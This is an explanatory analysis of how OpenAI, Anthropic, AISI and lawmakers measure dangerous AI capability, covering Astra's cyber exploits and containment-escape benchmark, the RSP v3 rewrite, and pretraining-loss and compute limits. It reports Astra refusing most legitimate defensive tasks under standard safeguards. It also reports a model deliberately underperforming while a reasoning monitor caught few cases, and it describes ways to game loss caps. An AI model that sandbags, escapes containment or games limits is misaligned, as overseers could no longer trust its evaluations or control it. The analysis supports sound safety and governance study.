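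| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break through software similar to OpenAI's own containment tools | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

A higher score does not show that a model has crossed a threshold, and the system card gives no score on these tests that would count as Critical. The strongest evidence came from attacks on real products in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer its research.

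After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra defeated the protections of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in both tests.

These tests closely match the first condition for Critical, since Astra found unknown flaws in hardened products and exploited them without human guidance. The second browser test was essential because, without it, OpenAI would have relied on an attack against a weaker product than the one people use.

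### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI withheld the products' names, their detailed configurations and the methods Astra used because some systems may still be vulnerable. This is a good reason, but without these details outsiders can't judge how well protected the targets were. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers, who can at least confirm that the flaws are real.

Other omissions are harder to justify on security grounds. The system card describes successes against a browser and an operating system, but it does not say how many products Astra attacked or how often it failed. Two successes in two attempts would support the word "many" better than two in twenty. OpenAI also did not state which of the two conditions Astra had met, although its summary follows the first. Its August announcement contained no scores, so readers can't tell exactly which results led OpenAI from doubt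 to a finding.

### Ten attempts on a simulated network

Tests by AISI, the British government institute, provide an outside indicator of cyber ability. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones" because separate puzzles don't show whether a model can sustain a long operation. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In a later AISI test, a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

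Ten attempts leave a wide range of possible success rates, so the apparent doubling is uncertain. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95 percent confidence interval contains every possible success rate that the observed result does not rule out at the 5 percent significance level.

| Model | Attempts completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
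| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3 to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap from 26 to 65 percent. Two equally capable versions would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. The results on "The Last Ones" therefore don't establish on their own that the later version is better. It may well be, since it was also the first model to complete AISI's second simulated network.

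Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards when a model's true success rate reached 50 percent. The first version scored below that level and the later one above it, but neither result rules out a true rate on the other side of 50 percent. Reliably detecting a difference as large as that between 30 and 60 percent would take about 40 attempts with each version. Estimating one version's rate to within ten percentage points would take about 100 attempts.

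One valid success in ten attempts is enough to show that a model can finish the task. Ten attempts can also show that a very low success rate is unlikely. Ten failures would be much less informative, because the confidence interval for the success rate would still extend to 31 percent.

The models' ranking also depends on the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4 percent on AISI's expert-level puzzles, ahead of Mythos Preview at 68.6 percent, although Mythos Preview had finished the network more often.

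AISI has released a tool that repeats tests where the uncertainty is high and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough. This uses a limited budget better than giving every task ten attempts. However, more attempts on "The Last Ones" would reduce only the uncertainty about performance on that network. Evaluators have to build more networks to learn how a model performs on others.

### Why cyber ability was easier to rule in

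Evaluators can test almost exactly the cyber ability that worries them, because a model can break into a real browser in a laboratory without harming anyone outside. In biology, they have to use harmless substitutes.

Software tests are also easier to score and repeat. A computer can check whether a model has obtained a secret that only a successful attack would reveal. Evaluators can reset the target and run the test again the same day, without recruiting anyone. Astra's browser test took 41 hours, while the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks and could not rule out a doubling of their success rate.

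Astra's own biology results were much less clear. It passed the indicative level on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thought two of those tests might be saturated. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 percent correctly, below the indicative level of 80 percent. It had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 percent, above the indicative level.

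Automatic scoring can also be wrong. OpenAI found that the public scoring program for another cyber test could not reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw, so it added an AI agent to check. But such mistakes are usually easy to investigate because an expert can run the attack again.

Deliberate underperformance would not weaken the cyber finding, since a model can't fake a working attack by doing badly on purpose. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the affected answers. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably, which weakens its findings that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement.

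### What the targets lacked

Finding a flaw is only part of a real attack. AISI's simulated networks are small, and the model starts with access to them. AISI notes that the networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that a model is not penalized for setting off alerts. A real company might notice the intruder after the first few steps and shut it out. A model that can finish the simulation may therefore still not meet the second condition for Critical, which requires hardened targets.

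OpenAI's tests used real products, but Astra could work on them for hours without anyone trying to stop it. On Irregular's shorter tasks, Astra averaged 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws and on simulated network attacks, but only 52 percent on evasion, which suggests that the lack of opposition in OpenAI's tests matters. An attacker would also have to reach the right victims and turn access to their computers into serious harm.

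The lack of defenders matters much less for the first condition than for predicting damage, because an attacker can build an exploit in private. AISI cautioned that its evidence does not show "when AI will reach specific capability thresholds", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

### The cost of acting

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly an additional 20 percent of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between projects. The monitoring system checks the model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI later added similar monitoring for customers who use Astra with tools, which it said came at "significant compute cost",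 but it gave no figure.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it reported "great cost and delays" to its research. The Hugging Face break-in prompted many of the same measures as the doubt about Astra, so nobody can say how much of the cost and delay came from the Critical trigger alone.

The standard safeguards also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI tested how often Astra would complete defensive tasks that involve building a demonstration attack, which security staff use to check whether a flaw is serious. Astra completed 2.4 percent of these tasks with the standard safeguards, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt work unrelated to cyber security. The restrictions limit a product OpenAI wants to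 sell, in a field that Fortune (2026) reports the company sees as a critical source of revenue.

### Was the finding overstated, or late?

Results from Irregular, OpenAI's outside tester, offer some support for the view that OpenAI overstated the finding. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category. OpenAI and Irregular therefore got different results on the kind of target that defines the threshold.

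The two may have used different standards for "fully hardened", and OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, so a failure in one set of tests does not disprove a success in the other. OpenAI's tests are good evidence that Astra can defeat some hardened products by itself, but weaker evidence that it can do so in "many" critical systems. That claim is hard to check without a count of failures. Treating Astra as Critical was still reasonable, because a developer that waited for a long list of compromised products would train and test the model without the required protections in the meantime.

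There is a stronger case that the finding came late. The safeguards for Critical are due during development, but a capability test needs a model that already exists. When OpenAI first doubted that Astra was below the threshold, it had already trained a version that could produce those results. Some of OpenAI's work also did not meet the security requirements it then introduced. The Hugging Face break-in had already shown that OpenAI could misjudge a model's cyber ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was not monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

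The policy was not ready either. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August, when it was already unclear whether Astra had reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise it. The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security standards. OpenAI had paused some of the work and continued the rest under the new controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on whether those controls counted as the required safeguards and standards, and on whether the requirement to halt applied before OpenAI had firmly concluded that Astra was Critical.

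OpenAI has since moved its checks to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

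## Why Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026

OpenAI was still revising its policy when GPT-6 Astra reached the highest threshold in it. Anthropic tried to avoid that position by publishing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026, before it had declared any model to be over its higher thresholds. The new version drops the general promise to hold a model back until the required safeguards are ready. One of Anthropic's reasons was that its tests had often failed to show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

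### What the thresholds were for

Anthropic explained the change in a post on the same day. It had wanted the thresholds to make safeguards a condition of launching a model, so that its own busy teams would treat them as urgent. It had also wanted the crossing of a threshold to prompt other companies and governments to act. If a model could support the production of a biological weapon from start to finish, for example, Anthropic would protect its own model, then use its evidence to persuade them to act too. It expected to need their help because it doubted it could build the safeguards for the highest levels alone.

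The thresholds largely worked inside the company. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, describes the work this took in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). To block dangerous biology answers, engineers had to fit classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and partners that sell Claude had to run the same classifiers. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort.

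The thresholds did much less to persuade outsiders. Other developers wrote similar policies, and laws in California, New York and the European Union began to require such documents, but no threshold led to joint action. Anthropic could say only that it could not rule the danger out, and it conceded that its "internal uncertainty translates into a weak external case" for action across the industry.

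### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic calls this problem the "zone of ambiguity". A model in this zone passes most of the tests that evaluators can run quickly, so the developer can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But the tests are so easy that passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic gave the example of biology, where it had supported a large laboratory trial. The results remained ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish.

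Karnofsky described the same gap as a "grey zone". More than nine months after turning on the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He concluded that he had been wrong to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough for companies to prevent harm but late enough to persuade governments.

The zone is wide partly because companies and governments want different amounts of proof. Suppose a developer adds safeguards once it sees a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, while a legislature will restrict the whole industry only at 90 percent. A model with a 50 percent chance of being dangerous would get safeguards from its developer but no response from the legislature. Better tests would help by moving the estimate towards 0 or 100 percent. A legislature willing to act at 40 percent would also close much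 of the gap, even without better tests.

### How much of the change measurement explains

Anthropic gave two other reasons. First, the political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little support in the federal government. Second, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND, an American research organisation, which judged that security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

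Unclear measurement explains why the thresholds failed to win support outside the company, and it helps explain why Anthropic now declines to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed one. It does not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A perfect test showing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have made the problem with that promise more urgent, because the old policy would have required protections that Anthropic did not know how to build. The company would have had to stop, potentially for years according to Karnofsky, while its competitors continued.

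The introduction to version 3.0 supports this reading. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which cautious companies fall behind and the least careful ones set the pace. It does not mention ambiguous tests. Karnofsky also began to push for the change in February 2025, three months before Anthropic had to decide about Opus 4. He wrote that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws in the policy, especially its requirement for safeguards that no company could achieve in time.

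Ambiguous evidence weakened the case for keeping the promise to pause. Pausing alone might be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but Karnofsky expected that a pause without compelling evidence would look like crying wolf and would probably help rivals raise money and recruit staff.

The old policy also put pressure on the people judging the evidence. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable decisions, but he had an interest in that conclusion. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund report the same incentive and note that it could give a misleading picture of the risk. Clear test results would leave less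 room for such pressure. Ambiguous tests were more dangerous because the required safeguards were impossible, which gave the company a strong reason to read doubtful results as reassuring.

### Which thresholds remain

Version 3.0 has four thresholds, which now appear in a table of recommendations for the whole industry, next to the more modest measures Anthropic promises to take on its own.

| Subject | Previous policy | Version 3.0 |
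|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Nearly the same, but only for chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Advanced weapons | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme | Significant help with new chemical or biological weapons far worse than COVID-19 |
| AI research, lower level | Fully automating an entry-level researcher's work | Dropped |
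| AI research, higher level | Dramatic acceleration of effective scaling | Compressing two years of AI progress into one |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No threshold | Sabotage that could lead to a later global catastrophe is plausible |

Anthropic removed the lower research threshold two weeks after saying that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed it. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to write a case about misalignment. Williams and Freund note that the company no longer promises one, although its new reports may contain some of the same analysis. Removing the threshold meant that Anthropic did not have to make a decision that its tests could not support, but it also removed an early warning.

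For known weapons, Anthropic found a better way around the measurement problem when it promised to keep protections at least as strong as those it already had. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi took this to mean that the protections should continue to apply to all of its models. If so, Anthropic does not have to prove that each new model needs them, and an ambiguous test result can no longer delay them. This works because the company has already built the protections and can afford to run them.

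The sabotage threshold also depends less on test results. Part of it is how heavily people rely on an AI system and how much access the system has to sensitive assets, which a company can check in its own records. The system must also have a moderate capacity to act on its own and deceive people. But sabotage only has to be *plausible*, so uncertainty about the system's abilities counts towards crossing the threshold.

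Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a model over the higher research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that it has contained the catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic would delay until its own protections were as good. Both promises require it to judge other companies' models or safeguards as well as its own. Karnofsky acknowledged that this is very hard, particularly for models that a competitor uses only internally.

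### Risk Reports instead of a yes or no

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to rule out that a model had crossed a threshold or apply the stronger safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it instead assesses in periodic Risk Reports how much risk remains after the safeguards. For each threat, it explains how the harm could happen, what its models can do and how well its protections work. It still has to discuss whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and it also has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

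The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the dangers that other companies' models would pose anyway.

A report of this kind can show a gradual change in risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to a news report carried by Webull, the company thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because recent incidents in cyber tests had made it less certain. A yes-or-no threshold might not have shown that change. However, a rating of "low" does not trigger any particular safeguard under the policy.

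The reports can also reveal failures that no capability test would find. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one from the August report. Anthropic had acted on its doubts about Opus 4, but between May 2025 and April 2026 its main safeguard, the classifiers against biological weapons, did not run on any traffic through the platforms it uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges.

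Version 3.0 required outside review of a report only if it covered a model over the research threshold and Anthropic had removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions apply. The first depends on a threshold that the company reworded in April and again in July, when it admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

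Karnofsky defended the late requirement by saying that outside review was new and the stakes were high. A reviewer sees sensitive information and can criticise the company publicly, while the company can't easily answer without revealing secrets. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the work. He agreed that the requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier, and said the company had set it late partly because it had run short of time.

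Anthropic has arranged several reviews that its policy did not require. Since April the Trust has also been able to require one, but thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thought it should at least do so next time.

### The new line for novel weapons

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its log of policy updates. Previously, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help capable attackers. Now it must be able to stand in for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to such a weapon.

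The policy's footnotes make the comparison more specific. The attackers might have millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates from leading universities. The experts they lack might number only a few hundred worldwide. Evaluators should compare what the attackers could do with the model to what they could do with only the best AI of 2023.

The revision made the threshold harder to reach in one respect and easier in another. A model now has to replace a top specialist through the whole process, from designing the weapon to spreading it, so significant help with some of the steps is not enough. But the weapon no longer has to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Consequences "comparable to or worse than" the pandemic's are enough. These changes are more than a "clarification", the word Anthropic used elsewhere.

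The new wording gives evaluators a clearer comparison to test. They could ask well-trained scientists using a model to design something harmless, then compare the results with a specialist's work. But there are only a few hundred such specialists, so it would be hard to recruit enough for a precise result. Evaluators could also conclude that a model hasn't reached the threshold because it falls short at one stage, even if a real team could get help with that stage elsewhere.

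Two weeks after the change, Anthropic applied the new wording to Claude Mythos 5 and reached its least certain verdict so far. A better definition is worth adopting even when the timing is awkward, but outsiders could judge a revision's effect more easily if the company reported its first verdict afterwards under both the old and new wording.

### Was the ambiguity foreseeable?

Critics have good evidence that Anthropic should have expected unclear results. The company admitted in October 2024 that it could not confidently predict how large its warning margins needed to be, and outside testers had raised similar doubts that January. Claims of foresight made only after the rewrite are weaker evidence. In a discussion of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader asked the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he had been right to call the policy empty, where he had said so in advance.

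Anthropic had prepared for uncertain evidence by treating a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, and this rule worked for Opus 4. The company was less prepared for how little this precaution would persuade anyone else. Karnofsky accepted that the 2023 proposals, which he had helped develop, overestimated how much the world would learn about risk from capability tests. He said he had always expected the first version to change a great deal.

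Some readers rejected that defence. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. A defender of the rewrite replied that the original plan had depended on governments turning company policies into law. He considered that extremely unlikely by 2026, so he thought relying on transparency instead made sense.

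### Whether doubt calls for stricter triggers

If a company can't tell whether a model is dangerous, it seems to need a trigger that activates safeguards sooner. This objection is persuasive where the safeguards are affordable. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 supports it, since the company applied stronger protections on uncertain evidence and later described their cost as reasonable.

Karnofsky's reply is strongest for the higher thresholds, where acting on doubt could mean stopping for years. He argued that burdensome commitments with modest benefits divert safety staff from more useful work and tempt people to follow a rule's wording while missing its purpose. A stricter trigger would also have increased the pressure he described on assessors.

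An early trigger does not have to require the most extreme safeguards. Version 3.0 suggests that earlier or "easier-to-measure" research thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible. Google introduced such lower levels in April, but Anthropic's July version still only suggested them. Adding them would have preserved more of the if-then structure without committing Anthropic to protections it could not build.

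### Who can check a risk judgement

With a threshold, outsiders can ask whether the developer ruled the danger out and, if not, whether the safeguards are on. Those questions are fairly simple, even when the answers are uncertain. It is harder to say what would prove a rating of "very low" wrong. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Williams and Freund add that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, so it is in effect "grading its own homework". They still became more positive about the change as they studied it, because they valued the new reports and published safety goals, and preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. But they thought the overall effect of the change would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies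 react.

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic can report more honestly when admitting a danger does not automatically force it to stop. The record since then is mixed. Anthropic called its verdict on Mythos 5 less clear than earlier ones and disclosed the missing classifiers, but METR found that the public version of the August report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

Outsiders can check a risk argument if they see enough of the evidence. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of the first Risk Report, raised significant objections to its reasoning, and concluded that it did not adequately support its risk rating of "very low". METR kept that verdict in an updated version of the review. The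 risk may still have been very low. But the 2025 rule triggered safeguards if Anthropic itself could not make its case, whereas version 3.0 does not trigger any when an outside reviewer finds that Anthropic has not made it.

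## Pretraining loss, compute and other substitutes for capability tests

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's judgement about how dangerous a model is, so some researchers and legislators would tie duties to a number that is easier to calculate, such as the computing power used in training. Such a number may not track the harm, though. Anyone with the training records can add up the computing power, but the total does not show whether the model could help a beginner make a virus. The laboratory trial with novices came much closer to measuring that, but it took over a year and its result was inconclusive.

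In late 2026 two senior scientists, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, publicly discussed pretraining loss as another candidate. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text before any later training.

### How to calculate the loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. For a test text of N tokens, the loss is

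L = −(1 ÷ N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on the tokens before it. Take a text of two tokens:

- The model gives the first token a probability of 80 percent, so the error is −ln 0.8 = 0.22.
- It gives the second token a probability of 20 percent, so the error is −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

The average is 0.92. Its exponential, 2.5, is the perplexity, meaning the model's predictions were as uncertain as a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens. OpenAI reports the loss as "log-perplexity".

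Developers measure loss on text they kept out of the training data. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki published the company's results, with the abilities that appeared at each level, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds his figures for a recent mathematics model and the range he expects next.

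| Model or range | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below about 2.2 | Major advances in cyber security and mathematics |
| Upgraded model given open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Answers to long-standing questions |
| Next range | 0.68 to 0.7 | About 2 | Unknown |

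### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to promise not to cross each limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects AI to contribute to fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly. PYMNTS noted that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

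The best argument for the proposal is that capability tests can find only the abilities somebody thought to test for. Pachocki says OpenAI does not know which abilities will appear in the next range and may not be testing for them. A limit on loss would apply whether or not anyone tested for those abilities. Measuring loss on a fixed dataset also takes little compute, and developers can do it before later training begins. They can forecast loss even earlier from smaller training runs, which gives some warning. Loss also falls when a developer finds a more efficient training method, an improvement that a measure of computing power would miss.

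Pretraining loss may give only a short warning, because it can start to fall much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

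Mint lists four weaknesses that Pachocki conceded. Companies use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss does not directly correspond to any task people care about. It also leaves out advances made after pretraining, such as the reasoning that makes recent models much more capable. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, because part of any text is unpredictable.

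How much a given fall in loss matters depends on that unknown floor. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.3, but half if it is 0.6. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the floor. If so, loss limits set at equal intervals would not mark equal increases in danger.

There is also no established way to translate a loss into a level of danger. Pachocki acknowledged that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth had predicted it. The first limit on loss would therefore be a guess, much like Anthropic's sixfold warning margin.

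### Kaplan's reply and other reactions

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. He welcomed OpenAI's data and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thought basing a limit on it had drawbacks that a complete scheme would need to address. One is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

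Kaplan's main concern was recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Pretraining loss is more relevant to that danger than to biological weapons, because automated researchers would improve pretraining, among other things. But it is an incomplete measure even of that danger. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) thought it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. That system could then probably build smarter successors despite a limit on pretraining loss.

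Other commentators mostly welcomed the publication but were divided about the measure. Cotra called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief did not consider different companies' scores directly comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought loss was a good candidate for one measure among several, but that on its own it missed at least half the picture. He wanted every leading developer to publish its figures, even if at first they could be compared only within one company.

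Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that the test data was OpenAI's code. Recent models train on more code, so they may predict that data better without having improved as much at everything else. Mowshowitz doubted that the curve was an artefact, but noted that OpenAI admitted using only a small amount of test data.

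### What a limit would have done from 2023 to 2025

If OpenAI had promised in 2023 to strengthen its safeguards when a model's loss reached 0.8, it would not have had to act on that promise for almost three years, by Mowshowitz's reading of the chart. He finds that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 125.8 to 153.8, its models' scores on security puzzles nearly tripled, and it first applied its High safeguards for biology. These gains in capability all came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before answering.

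In 2026 the limit would have worked better. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3, around the time OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber security, and kept falling in the months before GPT-6 Astra reached Critical. But a limit could also cause a false alarm. Mowshowitz reads the loss of GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, as similar to that of GPT-5.5, which could sometimes complete AISI's simulated network attack. A limit at that level would have imposed the same duties on both models, even though GPT-4.5 came out more than a year before any model completed the attack.

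Part of the flat stretch may be an illusion, because the loss depends on how a model divides text into tokens. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, and OpenAI changed its set of tokens again with GPT-4o. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. A model that divides the passage into 125 tokens has a loss of 0.80, while one that divides it into 110 has a loss of 0.91. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for this difference. If it did not, the later models may have been better predictors than they appear. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

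Data from other developers point the same way as OpenAI's record. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He corrected for their different tokens and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its loss and its release date:

score = a + b × loss + c × date

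The number c is the yearly rise in scores among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of the progress would have continued without any fall in loss. If the same holds at the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress.

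It may not hold there. OpenAI's 28-point rise over about two and three-quarter years, with little change in loss, is roughly 10 points a year, above the top of Ivanov's interval. And if a cap blocked progress in pretraining, companies would put more effort into other ways of improving their models. Ivanov's result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text or a miscellaneous mixture instead of code, which addresses part of Ord's objection. But it doesn't show whether the choice of code distorted OpenAI's own curve.

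OpenAI's flat years have a more favourable interpretation. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates abilities, and that prompts and later training only draw them out. On this view, GPT-4 already had much of the ability that GPT-5.2 later showed, and the difference was an elicitation gap that took nearly three years to close. GPT-4's loss would then have been a fair measure of what the model might eventually do. But nobody in 2023 knew how much undiscovered ability a model with a loss of 0.91 had, so a developer still could not have used the loss to decide which safeguards were necessary.

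### How a developer could inflate its loss

Developers normally try to make loss as low as possible. A limit on loss would give them a reason to keep it high, which is easy to do without making a model less useful. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so if the letter appears in the test, the average loss becomes infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

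A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a developer changes a model with a loss of 0.76 so that it gives 1% of the test's tokens a probability of one in a million each. Each of those tokens then has a loss of 13.8, which raises the average to about 0.89, close to GPT-4's figure.

Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and run extra training to undo any deliberate handicap. They expect auditors to catch crude tricks, but some changes are harder to classify. For good technical reasons, a company might start training its models to predict several tokens at once, or change how they divide up text, and raise the loss as a side effect. Developers would no longer gain from training on the test data, a familiar form of cheating, because it would lower the loss and bring the limit closer.

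A cap also leaves better methods unused. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated that each year, developers need about one-sixth as much training compute to reach the same level of ability (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). If research continued at that rate under a cap, a company that broke the agreement after a year could train with methods about six times as efficient. Thieves could also steal the methods and use them elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues still supported the cap, because delay gives people time to work on safety and a first standard can be improved. They preferred proposals that also slow research into better methods.

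### Training compute in the law

Legislators chose an even simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can decide that a model below the threshold also poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. California's law places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

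A developer can work out before training whether a model will cross a compute threshold. A common approximation for pretraining compute is six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion values and 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is just over the European threshold and about an eighth of the American one. California's law also counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so it covers some of what pretraining loss leaves out. It does not count the compute customers use to run the model.

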